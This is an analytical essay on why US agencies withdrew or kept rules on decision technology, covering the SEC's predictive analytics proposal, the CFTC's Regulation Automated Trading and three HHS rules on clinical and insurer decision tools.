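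This is the best evidence in the episode that the drafting mattered. The chair was committed to the rule, his side had a majority, and the court decision that would put part of the rule in doubt was still weeks away, yet he went back for another draft. A chair under pressure from the industry and members of Congress would rather credit good arguments than admit that the pressure had moved him. But Birdthistle had made the same concession eight months earlier, when there was less pressure.

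The SEC's next regulatory agenda, published in July 2024, made the plan official. Orrick's *SEC to issue second rounds of NPRM for RIA custody rule* (2024) reports that it scheduled second proposals on predictive analytics and the custody of clients' assets for around October. The custody proposal was technology-neutral, because its duties depended on whether an adviser controlled a client's assets. But it extended the old rule from securities to every kind of asset, including cash in banks, and PLANADVISER's *Swing Pricing, Predictive Analytics, Safeguarding SEC Proposals to be Re-Proposed* (2024) says that perhaps the most common complaint was that it would disrupt ordinary commercial lending. So the SEC planned to re-propose a technology-specific rule and a technology-neutral one at the same time, after critics had accused both of reaching too far. That fits an explanation based on breadth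 better than one based on the technology trigger.

The agenda's dates did not bind the SEC, and October passed without a new analytics proposal. Using two decades of agency reports ending in 2003, O'Connell (2008) calculated in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking* that the SEC took an average of 331 days to turn a proposal into a final rule. At that speed, even a proposal issued in October 2024 would not have become final until around September 2025, so once the SEC decided to start again, the rule's fate depended on the November election.

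However, the definition can't be the whole reason the SEC ran out of time. The Wealth Advisor's *SEC Appear to Consider Lengthening Timeline for AI Rule* noted that the same agenda put rules on outsourcing and cybersecurity in the final stage of adoption. The SEC had no plans to redraft those rules, but it did not finish them before January 2025 either.

### The Fifth Circuit ruling

On 5 June 2024, in a suit brought by six industry groups, the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down SEC rules for advisers to private funds. The rules, which the SEC had adopted in August 2023, included requirements for quarterly fee statements and annual audits. A unanimous panel held that the SEC had exceeded its authority because neither of the two sections of the Investment Advisers Act it relied on allowed the rules (Paul Weiss, *Fifth Circuit Vacates Private Fund Adviser Rule*).

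One of these was section 211(h), the Dodd-Frank provision on sales practices and conflicts of interest. The court decided that this section protects only "retail customers", meaning ordinary individuals, and so gives the SEC no power over private funds and their investors. The other was section 206(4), which lets the SEC make rules to prevent fraud by advisers. Goodwin's *Fifth Circuit Vacates the Private Funds Rules* (2024) says the SEC lost on this section partly because it had not defined the fraud it was trying to prevent.

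The analytics proposal relied on section 211(h) for its rules on advisers, and Morgan Lewis' *Fifth Circuit Vacates SEC Private Fund Adviser Rules in Full* (2024) immediately pointed out that the ruling put the proposal at risk. The part that covered investors in hedge funds and private equity funds looked doomed, at least in any case that reached the Fifth Circuit. The part that covered ordinary clients did not, because the court had read the section as being about exactly those people. The ruling also did not affect the separate Dodd-Frank provision on brokers. The SEC could therefore have dropped private funds from the proposal and still covered trading apps.

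The ruling came almost three weeks after Gensler asked for a modified version, so it cannot have caused his request. It may well have slowed the redraft. It may also have slowed the SEC's outsourcing and cybersecurity proposals for advisers, which were based on section 206(4), the anti-fraud power that the court had just narrowed.

The private fund rules were technology-neutral. They applied to anyone who advised a private fund, whatever technology the adviser used, and the court threw them out entirely. If an agency lacks power over a group of people, it can't regulate them with either a technology-specific or a technology-neutral rule.

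### Fourteen proposals on one day

Gensler left on 20 January 2025, when President Trump took office. Uyeda became acting chair, and Paul Atkins, a former commissioner, took over as chair in April. Both 2023 dissenters were now in the majority.

On 12 June 2025 the SEC withdrew the analytics proposal and 13 others in a single notice. It said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would publish a new proposal if it decided to act in any of these areas. Tang and Schmieder (2025), in *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules*, observe that the SEC gave no reason. The notice does not mention spreadsheets, cost or the Fifth Circuit.

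The notice identifies the proposals only by Federal Register (FR) volume and page. The law firm Proskauer published a list of their titles and dates, so readers can match each citation to a proposal and sort the proposals by trigger.

| Proposal | Federal Register | What would have triggered the duties |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology trigger** | | |
| Predictive data analytics | 88 FR 53960, August 2023 | Using covered technology with investors |
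| **Arguable** | | |
| Definition of "exchange" | 87 FR 15496, March 2022 | Bringing buyers and sellers together, including through communication protocols |
| Security of the consolidated audit trail | 85 FR 65990, October 2020 | Taking part in one named database of trades |
| **Neutral trigger, duties about computer systems** | | |
| Cybersecurity at advisers and funds | 87 FR 13524, March 2022 | Being an adviser or fund |
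| Cybersecurity at brokers and exchanges | 88 FR 20212, April 2023 | Being a broker, exchange or similar body |
| Reliability of market systems | 88 FR 23146, April 2023 | Being an important market institution |
| **No technology in the trigger or the main duties** | | |
| Custody of client assets | 88 FR 14672, March 2023 | Controlling clients' assets |
| Outsourcing by advisers | 87 FR 68816, November 2022 | Hiring others for essential functions |
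| Best execution | 88 FR 5440, January 2023 | Handling customers' orders |
| Order competition | 88 FR 128, January 2023 | Filling small investors' orders in-house |
| Environmental and social disclosures | 87 FR 36654, June 2022 | Using such factors in investing |
| Volume-based exchange pricing | 88 FR 76282, November 2023 | Charging by trading volume |
| Reports of large swap positions | 88 FR 41338, June 2023 | Holding a large position |
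| Shareholder proposals | 87 FR 45052, July 2022 | Leaving a shareholder's proposal off the ballot |

Eight of the 14 proposals in the June 2025 notice involve almost no technology, and on the strictest reading only the analytics proposal has a technology trigger. A proposal therefore didn't need a technology trigger to be withdrawn. It didn't need a broad definition either. The shareholder rule was narrow and would have reworded three of the grounds on which a company may exclude a shareholder's proposal. A company could have excluded a proposal as already implemented only if it had implemented the "essential elements", according to *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025).

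What nearly all of them have in common is Gensler. Thirteen date from his time as chair. The exception is the audit trail proposal, which the SEC made in October 2020, during Trump's first term, and which had been gathering dust for almost five years. (The notice describes all 14 as dating from between March 2022 and November 2023, which is wrong for this one.)

Every proposal in this comparison was withdrawn, so the comparison can't show whether technology-specific proposals are withdrawn more often than neutral ones. To find out, we would also have to count the proposals that Gensler's SEC adopted and those his successors did not withdraw. At least one was left in place at the time, since Proskauer noticed that the list of withdrawals did not include a joint proposal with the Treasury to require advisers to verify their customers' identities. Even a complete count would tell us little about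 technology triggers in general, because we have only one clear case.

The new majority could have objected specifically to this rule even though it withdrew many rules at once, and Peirce plainly did. In March 2025 she said that the SEC had "broadly and clumsily" tried to regulate predictive analytics. But the withdrawal did not depend on her objection. If the SEC had written a narrow rule for trading apps in 2023 and had still not finished it by January 2025, the new majority would almost certainly have withdrawn it too, as it did the shareholder rule.

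If the narrow rule had been easier to defend and the SEC had adopted it in the summer of 2024, Atkins would have had to rescind it, which is much slower than withdrawing a proposal, and he might have had more urgent things to do. The definition therefore most plausibly contributed to the withdrawal by delaying adoption. But that delay may not have been decisive, since the outsourcing and cybersecurity proposals had reached the final stage and still missed the deadline.

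### What researchers know about withdrawals and comments

A rule can be withdrawn because it is bad or because the timing is bad, and the two have long been confused. In August 1992, President George H. W. Bush's transport department proposed loosening the limits on truck drivers' hours. The proposal received 67,922 comments and petition signatures, and the Clinton administration withdrew it two weeks after taking office. O'Connell mentions the case in passing. It would be hard to tell from the public record whether the comments or the election led to the withdrawal.

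Her main contribution is a statistical estimate of how the number of withdrawals varied with political events. She built a database from the agendas that federal agencies publish twice a year and counted withdrawals at ten agencies, including the SEC, for each year from 1983 to 2002, which gave her 200 observations.

Withdrawals were most clearly linked to control of Congress. Agencies withdrew roughly twice as many rules, other things being equal, in the year after one party took control of Congress from the other. They also withdrew about 50% more when Republicans controlled both chambers. They withdrew about 15% more in a president's first year, but that estimate was too imprecise to distinguish from no effect.

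The estimate for a change of party in the White House is too imprecise to count for or against blaming the 2024 election. It was negative, but the margin of error runs from a fall in withdrawals of about three-quarters to nearly a tripling. Only two such changes happened in those 20 years (1993 and 2001), and the model cannot easily separate their effect from that of presidents' first years in general. The simple counts are closer to the popular picture, with withdrawals by cabinet departments peaking in 1995, after Republicans won Congress, and in 2001 and 2002, after the second President Bush took office. Even the result for Congress is somewhat fragile, since it narrowly loses statistical significance when O'Connell controls for the previous year's withdrawals.

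O'Connell found that, compared with other agencies, independent agencies such as the SEC withdrew about a third more rules under Republican presidents than under Democratic ones. In January 2025 Republicans took the White House and the Senate and kept the House, so O'Connell's results suggest there would be many withdrawals that year, whatever the quality of the proposals.

Her figures are counts, so they don't show what share of proposals fail, and they stop long before 2025. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture* has newer data on a narrower practice, in which a new president withdraws documents that are on public display but not yet published in the Federal Register. It found few such withdrawals at the last two transitions, with more under Trump than under Biden, though some were important.

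Studies have found that comments can change rules. Yackee and Yackee examined over 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that businesses influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not, and that business influence grew with business's share of the comments. Maraam Dwidar's more recent work is more encouraging for other commenters. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, she described evidence that agencies change rules in response to interest groups, especially when different kinds of organisation form a coalition.

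The finding about business influence fits what happened in 2024 rather well, since the industry complained about the definition and the chair agreed to revise it. But Yackee and Yackee measured influence on final rules, and the analytics proposal never became one. Their study is better evidence that the industry could have obtained a narrower rule than that it could have blocked the rule.

### What the SEC has done about AI since

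Peirce's remark about clumsiness comes from *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, her speech to an SEC roundtable on AI in March 2025. She left open the possibility of regulation, asking the participants how the SEC could keep any guidance or rules from quickly becoming outdated and how its actions could "remain technologically agnostic".

Atkins's main response has been to decline to write new rules. In December 2025 an investor advisory committee was considering whether the SEC should make companies define AI and report how they use it and how their boards oversee it. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Chairman Atkins Spurns AI Reporting Push for Companies* (2025) reports that he rejected the idea because companies must already disclose anything material. In *SEC Chair Atkins Discusses AI and Capital Markets* (2026), Atkins called the SEC's mandate to protect investors "technology neutral"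 and warned against adding disclosure items for each new technology. In *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* (May 2026), he promised that the SEC would not "cement today's technology as the standard for tomorrow". The AI Task Force he set up in August 2025 deals with the agency's own use of AI and does not regulate anyone.

The SEC still uses existing law in cases involving AI. The agency began bringing cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI, under Gensler, and PLANADVISER's *What Can the SEC Do With AI* describes a further case under Atkins, against the head of a startup. These are ordinary fraud cases, which do not require a definition of AI.

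Examinations are a less visible method. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) reports that SEC examiners have been asking how firms train and supervise staff who use technology, including AI. In October 2026, according to The Professions Cloud's *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (2026), the director of the investment management division told advisers not to wait for guidance. An adviser may reasonably conclude that she should write an AI policy before the examiners arrive. She would then have something like a technology-specific duty, without the SEC having proposed it, estimated its cost or taken comments on it.

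The SEC has returned to at least one subject on the June 2025 list of withdrawn proposals. In October 2026 it published new custody proposals, this time with much attention to crypto assets, and comments are due on 7 December. On AI, it has not gone beyond discussion. AiSeek's *SEC sets November 9 roundtable on machine-readable data and Super Intelligence* (2026) describes plans for a public discussion of uses, risks and costs, without a draft rule.

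Some brokerages now let customers connect another company's AI agent to their accounts and have it trade for them. In June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other House Democrats sent Atkins 13 questions about this practice, including whether a broker still owes its usual duties when the customer brings the agent and whether the agent's developer must register with the SEC. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues raised by the 2023 proposal. The blog elmerdata.ai reported finding no public reply by 13 August, two weeks after the lawmakers' deadline.

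The 2023 rule probably would not have solved their problem. An AI trading agent would certainly have counted as covered technology, but the duties applied only when a firm used the technology in its dealings with an investor. Here the investor chooses the agent, another company runs it, and the brokerage says it neither controls nor supervises the agent. The rule might therefore not have applied to the trading agent, even though it would have covered the adviser's spreadsheet.

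## Why did the CFTC drop its rule on automated trading?

In June 2020, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, withdrew a proposed rule on trading algorithms. Unlike the SEC, which gave no reason for withdrawing its analytics proposal, the CFTC listed the policies it was rejecting and proposed a replacement at the same meeting.

Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. Farmers and manufacturers use them to protect themselves against price changes, and trading firms use them to make money. For decades people traded futures by shouting in pits, and the CFTC wrote its rules for that kind of trading. According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2015), over 95% of futures trading on exchanges was electronic by 2014, and automated systems took part in over 60% of it.

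Software had also caused or worsened some expensive accidents. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, stock-index futures and many shares fell and recovered very quickly, and staff at the CFTC and SEC concluded that automated selling can set off more selling in a stressed market. In 2012 a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. In November 2015 all three sitting CFTC commissioners voted to propose Regulation Automated Trading, or Reg AT.

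### What Reg AT would have required

Reg AT was a technology-specific rule, because a trader's duties depended on whether the trader used algorithms. Trading counted as algorithmic if a computer decided anything about an order, such as its timing, price, size or destination, and the order then went to the exchange electronically. The only exception was an order whose every detail a person had typed in. A grain merchant who typed in an order for 50 wheat contracts at a fixed price would have been trading manually, unless her software then split the order into five parts. The definition also covered programs that only chose where to send an order. The similar European definition left these out, but the CFTC thought they could disrupt a market as badly as other trading algorithms.

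The duties would have applied to firms already registered with the CFTC that traded algorithmically, and to some that had never had to register. These unregistered firms traded their own money algorithmically and had "direct electronic access", meaning that their orders reached the exchange without first going through a clearing broker, which guarantees customers' trades. They would have had to register as "floor traders", a category that dates from pit trading. The CFTC expected the rule to cover about 420 firms, roughly 100 of them newly registered.

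The rule would have required each of these firms to limit how fast its systems sent messages and how large its orders could be, keep order prices within set bounds, and be able to shut off its algorithms and cancel their orders. The firm's clearing broker and the exchange would have had to apply similar controls, so an order would have passed through three layers of checks. The CFTC specified the kinds of controls but let firms choose the limits. Firms would also have had to test and monitor their systems and send the exchange an annual report, which the exchange would have had to review.

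The most contentious requirement concerned source code, the human-readable instructions that make up a program. Firms would have had to keep a "source code repository" that recorded who made each important change, when and why. The CFTC's general record-keeping rule would have applied to the repository, so its staff could have inspected the code without a subpoena.

### A hundred letters

The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) lists 54 comment letters on the 2015 proposal, 19 more after a public roundtable in June 2016, and another 27 on a revised version issued that November. The agency's online file, *Comments for Proposed Rule 80 FR 78824* (2015), has 166 entries, and the agency does not explain the difference.

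According to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), many commenters thought the rule would cover far more than 420 firms. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, calculated that if only half of registered fund operators and trading advisers used algorithms to carry out trades, the rule would cover at least 1,270 firms in those two categories alone. It added that the total could reach tens of thousands if each fund or managed account counted separately.

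Much of the uncertainty came from the definition of direct access, which depended on whether an order was "routed through" a clearing broker. Many traders use software that their broker controls but another company owns and maintains. CME, which runs the largest US futures exchanges, warned that the definition would cover thousands of firms if it included orders sent through such software. It also warned that the definition might cover no one, because existing rules already required brokers to screen automated orders. Since both readings were plausible, the definition's vagueness was as much a problem as its breadth.

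Commenters also called three layers of controls redundant and costly, but they objected most strongly to the requirement to make source code available for inspection. A trading firm's code may be its most valuable property, and it reveals how the firm will trade as well as how it has traded. Firms feared leaks and hacking, and many wanted the CFTC to have to get a subpoena before seeing the code. Some argued that inspection without one would be unconstitutional. Trading Technologies, a software company, asked whether the rule would cover Microsoft's code if a trader built an algorithm in Excel.

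Other commenters doubted that the code would be much use to the CFTC. Trading firms said at the roundtable that if an algorithm went wrong, they would look for the cause first in its log files, which record what the system did and what data it received.

Some commenters supported parts of the rule, though the withdrawal notice gives the impression that all of them were hostile. In it, the CFTC said that all 19 letters sent after the roundtable "expressed concern" about the rule. One of these letters came from Better Markets, the campaign group that later backed the SEC's analytics proposal, and it supported the source code duty. Better Markets had called this duty the most important provision in the rule in an earlier letter. The Managed Funds Association also accepted that firms should preserve their code and produce it when appropriate. It objected to the "repository" and to how the CFTC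 would get access.

### How the 2016 version changed the rule

The CFTC responded to the complaint about the number of firms covered by adding a volume test. The full set of duties would have applied only to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, across all products and US futures exchanges. The agency estimated that about 120 firms would meet the test. A legal summary on JD Supra divides them into 50 new registrants and 70 existing ones.

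The definition of algorithmic trading stayed the same, while the definition of direct access expanded to cover every electronic order except those a broker received from an unaffiliated person by voice or in writing. The CFTC chose not to list types of connection because the list would go out of date. Since neither definition had narrowed, the reduction in the rule's scope came almost entirely from the volume test. One hedge fund association thought the CFTC should have fixed the definition of algorithmic trading instead. Others pointed out that a small firm's faulty program can also disrupt a market, and that firms could split up their trading to stay under the volume threshold.

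The CFTC wrote an anti-evasion clause to deal with splitting. To deal with small firms, it required brokers and exchanges to apply basic controls to all electronic orders, whether or not an algorithm was involved. Several exchanges and trade groups had asked for this extension, and were willing to accept a broader rule when most of them already met the duty it imposed.

The revised version also cut the layers of controls from three to two and replaced the annual reports with a shorter certification. Firms would still have had to keep their source code, and now their log files, for five years. The CFTC made clear that this duty did not extend to the code of Excel itself. Staff could no longer have demanded the code unless the commissioners voted for either a subpoena or a "special call", which the CFTC's market surveillance staff already used to get other information.

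The commissioners approved this version two to one on 4 November 2016. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, reported that the Republican commissioner, Christopher Giancarlo, voted no mainly because of the source code provision. He had voted for the original proposal and said he usually supported publishing proposals for comment even when he had serious doubts about them.

Giancarlo's main argument was that the rule gave owners of code no opportunity to challenge the scope and timing of a special call, as they can with a subpoena. The special call would not have been any faster, since both would have needed a vote of the commissioners. He also doubted that the CFTC could keep the code safe, and cited the theft of 21.5 million records from the government's personnel office. He wanted the rule to commit staff to reading code only at the owner's premises or on computers without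 an internet connection.

Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chair, replied that the agency had long inspected human traders' records without a subpoena, including confidential records of their strategies. He thought the rules "should not favor one method over another" and that nobody should be able to avoid scrutiny by using a machine. He was using technology neutrality to defend a duty that applied only to users of one technology. That is a good argument for making firms preserve their code, but a weaker one for letting the agency inspect it without a subpoena. Massad said staff might use an offline computer in a secure room, but he did not put this safeguard in the rule, and he never really explained what surveillance staff would lose by using a subpoena.

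The revised rule would also have created a new problem for trading firms that used other companies' software. These firms would have had to obtain certifications from their suppliers and, in Giancarlo's reading, would have been legally responsible for handing over the suppliers' code, which they did not have. Suppliers had already said they would refuse to provide it.

According to the CFTC, commenters on the 2016 version mainly objected that it was too prescriptive, that its controls could overlap, and that its benefits did not justify its costs. The CFTC's summary does not include complaints about how many firms the rule would cover. The volume test may have largely resolved those complaints, but the rule still had determined opponents.

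### Three rejected policies and three new principles

Donald Trump won the presidency four days after the vote, and Giancarlo became acting chair in January 2017. The CFTC took no further steps to adopt Reg AT. On 25 June 2020 it voted three to two to withdraw the rule, with Republicans in favour and Democrats opposed.

The CFTC said it was rejecting three policies: requiring traders to register if they neither held customers' money nor acted as intermediaries, obtaining source code without a subpoena, and prescribing particular risk controls. The chair, Heath Tarbert, also objected to the premise that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading.

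Tarbert also argued that Reg AT would have become obsolete. He said it would have "frozen in time" a list of controls that the CFTC drew up in 2015, while markets kept changing. He added that computing power should have grown at least tenfold since then, but his own footnote says it doubles every two years, which would make the increase about fivefold. More importantly, faster computers do not make a limit on order size obsolete. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2020), the replacement he was introducing, praises exchanges for using message limits, maximum order sizes and checks that a trader's system is still connected. Reg AT would have required much the same kinds of control.

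Reg AT could still have become outdated, and its supporters knew it. Orrick quotes Sharon Bowen, a Democratic commissioner, predicting in 2015 that the CFTC would need to update the rule regularly. The proposal relied partly on industry self-regulators to add to it as trading changed.

The replacement consists of three principles for exchanges, which the CFTC adopted in December 2020 largely as it had proposed them. An exchange must have rules for its traders that prevent, detect and reduce disruptions associated with electronic trading. It must put all electronic orders through its own risk controls before executing them. And it must promptly tell the CFTC about any significant disruption to its trading platform. An exchange complies with the first two principles if its rules and controls are "reasonably designed", which the CFTC takes to mean objectively reasonable.

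| | Reg AT, 2015 | Reg AT, 2016 | Risk Principles, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Algorithmic traders, clearing brokers, exchanges | The largest algorithmic traders, brokers, exchanges | Exchanges |
| Trading covered | Algorithmic | Algorithmic, with basic controls on all electronic orders | All electronic |
| Firms in the trader category | About 420 by the CFTC's estimate, thousands by some commenters' | About 120 | None |
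| Risk controls | Listed types, at three levels | Listed types, at two levels | Whatever is reasonable, at the exchange |
| Testing by traders | Set standards | Set standards, with certification by software suppliers | Left to exchange rules |
| Reporting | Annual reports from traders and brokers to exchanges | Annual certifications | Exchanges report significant disruptions to the CFTC |
| Source code | Staff may inspect it without a subpoena | Commissioners must approve a subpoena or special call | No new duty; the CFTC can still use a subpoena |

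### Did the replacement ask for anything new?

Rostin Behnam, one of the two Democrats, voted against both the withdrawal and the new principles. He thought the CFTC was asking exchanges to do nothing new, since it had written that they were already dealing with "most, if not all" of the risks and might not need to do anything more. An existing rule already required exchanges to have controls against market disruptions. He also called the principles a "blank check", because the CFTC had not defined a disruption and could decide after an accident that an exchange's controls had been unreasonable. Both complaints can be right, since a vague rule may require little of exchanges until the regulator decides to enforce it.

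Dan Berkovitz, the other Democrat, agreed that the principles would probably have no practical effect, but voted to put them out for comment as a small step forward. He saw some value in requiring exchanges to make rules for their traders, because faulty orders begin with traders. FIA's *CFTC withdraws Reg AT, advances supplemental electronic trading proposal* (2020) reports that the commission voted four to one to propose the principles.

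Supporters of the principles did not really dispute the dissenters' description. Brian Quintenz, a Republican, considered it a strength that the proposal "merely codifies" what exchanges already did. He thought exchanges and traders had every incentive to prevent disruptions, and would keep improving their controls if the CFTC did not prescribe specific ones.

A surge in trading messages in 2019 offers some support to both sides. In September and October, message traffic in CME's Eurodollar futures, which track interest rates, reportedly rose tenfold. CME raised its penalties for exceeding its message limits and began cutting off repeat offenders. Behnam argued that a CFTC rule requiring controls such as message limits could have prevented the surge, but CME already had such limits. Reg AT would also have required limits inside each large trading firm, which might have helped, although each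 firm would have decided how strict to make them. CME responded sensibly, but only after its existing controls had failed to prevent the problem.

The adoption of the principles is little evidence that they made markets safer. If exchanges already had the required controls, calm markets afterwards would not be evidence that the principles worked.

### The drafting and the election

The CFTC addressed the same risk with a prescriptive rule, Reg AT, that failed and a principles-based rule that it adopted. The switch to principles may not explain the different outcomes, because the CFTC also dropped the source code duty, the new registrations and all the direct duties on traders, leaving a rule that cost almost nothing to obey. A principles-based rule that required expensive changes might have met as much resistance as Reg AT did.

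Whether Reg AT was prescriptive or principles-based is open to argument. Massad and Behnam both called it principles-based because it left firms to set their own limits, and Better Markets had complained that it was too principles-based. The EU has required algorithmic traders to apply a detailed list of controls since January 2018, so a prescriptive rule on this subject can be adopted.

The source code dispute is a better explanation of why Reg AT lost support. It turned a unanimous vote into a divided one, and it concerned a provision that the CFTC could have removed without changing the risk controls. Behnam argued in 2020 that dislike of a few provisions was no reason to throw away the rest. Massad might have kept Giancarlo's vote by requiring a subpoena, though Giancarlo had other objections. Time was also short, because comments on the 2016 version were due on 24 January 2017, four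 days after the new president took office.

Party control of the agency therefore changed before it could finish the rule, as happened later at the SEC. Even so, the CFTC's withdrawal is better evidence than the SEC's about whether a rule's content led the agency to drop it, because the new majority waited more than three years, voted on this rule separately and said which policies it was rejecting. Behnam then led the agency from January 2021 to January 2025 without reviving Reg AT. He may have had more urgent priorities, but Republican control cannot explain why the agency left the rule alone during those four years.

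## How did three definitions of decision software fare in US health regulation?

In 2024, three agencies in the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued two rules and a proposal about tools that help doctors and insurers make decisions about patients. Each agency covered a different set of tools. The health IT office covered models that learn from data, if they came with certified record software. The civil rights office covered any tool that supports a clinical decision, including a paper chart. The Medicare agency proposed covering almost anything that computes, but only at private insurers.

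The Medicare agency dropped its proposal in April 2025, and the health IT office repealed its requirements for models in October 2026. Only the civil rights rule remains, and it is the only one of the three with a technology-neutral definition. That does not explain why it survived, because HHS never gave the breadth of either of the other definitions as a main reason for dropping the proposal or repealing the requirements.

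### A list of facts about each model

In 2021, 96% of American hospitals had federally certified software for keeping health records, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025). Certification is voluntary for developers, but hospitals need certified software for some Medicare programs. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the certification requirements, and in January 2024 it published a rule known as HTI-1, which added requirements for "predictive decision support interventions".

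The definition covered technology that supports decisions using "algorithms or models that derive relationships from training data", according to Crowell & Moring's *Taking a Closer Look at ONC's AI Transparency Regulations* (2024). The output could be a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The definition applied regardless of the technology's risk or intended use, as DLA Piper's *HHS finalizes significant changes to the ONC Health IT Certification Program* (2023) notes. On its face, it treated a model that predicts missed appointments the same as one that predicts heart failure.

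For each such model, a developer had to give users 31 "source attributes", often called a model card. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including who funded the tool, what it was for, what it should not do, which demographic data it used, and what data the developer had trained and tested it on. The software had to give users access to a plain-language version of these attributes. Developers also had to assess and manage the risks of their models. These duties began in January 2025.

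ONC's 2023 proposal would also have covered other companies' models if the certified software enabled or connected to them. Developers objected that they could not vouch for models they had not built, and the final rule covered only models that a developer supplied as part of its own product. Crowell & Moring note that another company's model was not covered even when its results appeared in the certified software while a doctor was working. A hospital that could get the facts about such a model could enter them itself.

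The list was supposed to help hospitals avoid bad models. ONC's main example was sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested a sepsis model that came with the record software of Epic, the largest US supplier. The model missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis and performed much worse than Epic's own figures had suggested. ONC estimated that if hospitals could compare models and choose more sensitive ones, the savings on sepsis alone might reach $3 billion over ten years.

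### The civil rights rule and the paper chart

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010 forbids discrimination in health programs that receive federal money, including nearly every hospital and many insurers. In 2022 HHS proposed to say explicitly that this ban applied to "clinical algorithms", but didn't define the term. Most of the proposal dealt with other subjects, and it drew more than 85,000 comments in all. Some commenters asked what counted as an algorithm, and doctors worried about being liable for flaws in software they had not written.

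The final rule, published in May 2024, replaced "clinical algorithms" with "patient care decision support tools". The term means "any automated or non-automated tool, mechanism, method, technology, or combination thereof" that supports clinical decision-making. It covers flowcharts, formulas and the programs insurers use to approve treatment, but not tools for billing, scheduling or managing supplies.

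The civil rights office had a good reason to include tools that are not automated. For years, a standard equation for kidney function included an adjustment for race that made Black patients' kidneys appear healthier, which could delay their referral for a transplant. The law exists to prevent this kind of harm, but a rule about AI might well not have covered an equation that anyone could work out on a calculator.

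A hospital or insurer must not discriminate through its use of a tool. Since May 2025 it has also had to make "reasonable efforts" to find out which of its tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The office responded to concerns about liability by holding users responsible for their own decisions and considering their size, resources and what the developer had told them. It did not prescribe a test or a number of hours, so a rural clinic can do much less than a university hospital.

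This definition is even broader than the SEC's "covered technology", yet it caused far less trouble, probably because a broad definition creates few problems when the rule requires little for harmless cases. Hospitals don't have to test and document every tool the definition covers. They have to look for certain inputs, and if a tool has none of them, the extra duty ends there.

However, a search for inputs can miss a biased tool. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed that a widely used program for selecting patients for extra care was biased against Black patients. The program predicted future medical costs without using race, but the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. A hospital that searched its tools for protected traits, as the rule requires, could pass over that program. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but someone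 would first have to discover the bias.

### The Medicare Advantage guardrails

Medicare Advantage plans provide Medicare benefits through private insurers, which receive a fixed payment per member and so usually keep more money when they approve less care. Patients had sued large insurers for allegedly using algorithms to cut off nursing care too early. In late 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, proposed AI "guardrails" for the 2026 plan year.

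CMS took its definition of an "automated system" from the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*. It covered "any system, software, or process that uses computation" to determine outcomes, make or aid decisions, or perform several other functions. It excluded only passive infrastructure that had no influence on a decision, so a spreadsheet would have qualified.

But the definition hardly mattered, because the duty was nearly technology-neutral. Plans would have had to provide services equitably, "whether from human or automated systems", and to use any automated system in a way that preserved equitable access. CMS presented this as spelling out obligations plans already had, which implied little new cost. The American Hospital Association, whose members dispute denied claims with insurers, supported the guardrails.

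In April 2025, under the new administration, CMS published the final rule for 2026 without the guardrails. CMS acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and said it might return to the subject, but it did not answer the comments or explain what was wrong with the proposal. It also left out proposals for Medicare coverage of obesity drugs and for an annual analysis of how plans' approval policies affected disadvantaged members. As with the SEC's 14 withdrawals, an objection to the definition of AI cannot explain all three omissions. In 2025, the word "equitable" in the guardrails proposal was probably a bigger obstacle to its adoption than the word "automated".

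Plans gained little freedom from this. A 2023 CMS rule already required them to base medical necessity decisions on the individual patient's circumstances, and in February 2024 the agency told them that the rule applied when they used an algorithm. A plan may use a prediction of how long a typical patient needs nursing care, but it may not end a patient's care based on that prediction alone.

CMS is testing AI-assisted review of treatment requests in traditional Medicare in six states. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the project's records. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), CMS sent compliance demands to four of the six companies involved within three months, over late decisions, apparently inaccurate denials and a website that was not ready. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate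 rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest.

The system is supposed to pass doubtful cases to people, so that gap is not simply an error rate. It is still useful to know that clinicians approved more than half of the requests the AI had not, and CMS could have measured the same share if clerks had done the first review instead. None of CMS's complaints to the companies depended on a definition of AI.

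### One sepsis score, three definitions

A sepsis score can come from a machine-learning model or from a paper form where a nurse adds up points for temperature, breathing and blood pressure. The three definitions differ in which of these methods they cover.

| Version of the score | HTI-1 | Section 1557 rule | Medicare Advantage proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model supplied with the hospital's record software | Covered, with the full list of facts | Covered | Not covered |
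| The same model, bought from a separate company | No list required | Covered | Not covered |
| Points chosen by a panel of doctors, built into the record software | Covered, with a shorter list | Covered | Not covered |
| The same points on paper | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| Learned model that a Medicare Advantage plan uses when deciding whether to approve a hospital stay | Not covered | Covered | Covered |

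The shorter list in the third row comes from HTI-1's other category, "evidence-based" interventions. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) starts that list with a citation for the research or guideline behind the tool and the name of the tool's developer.

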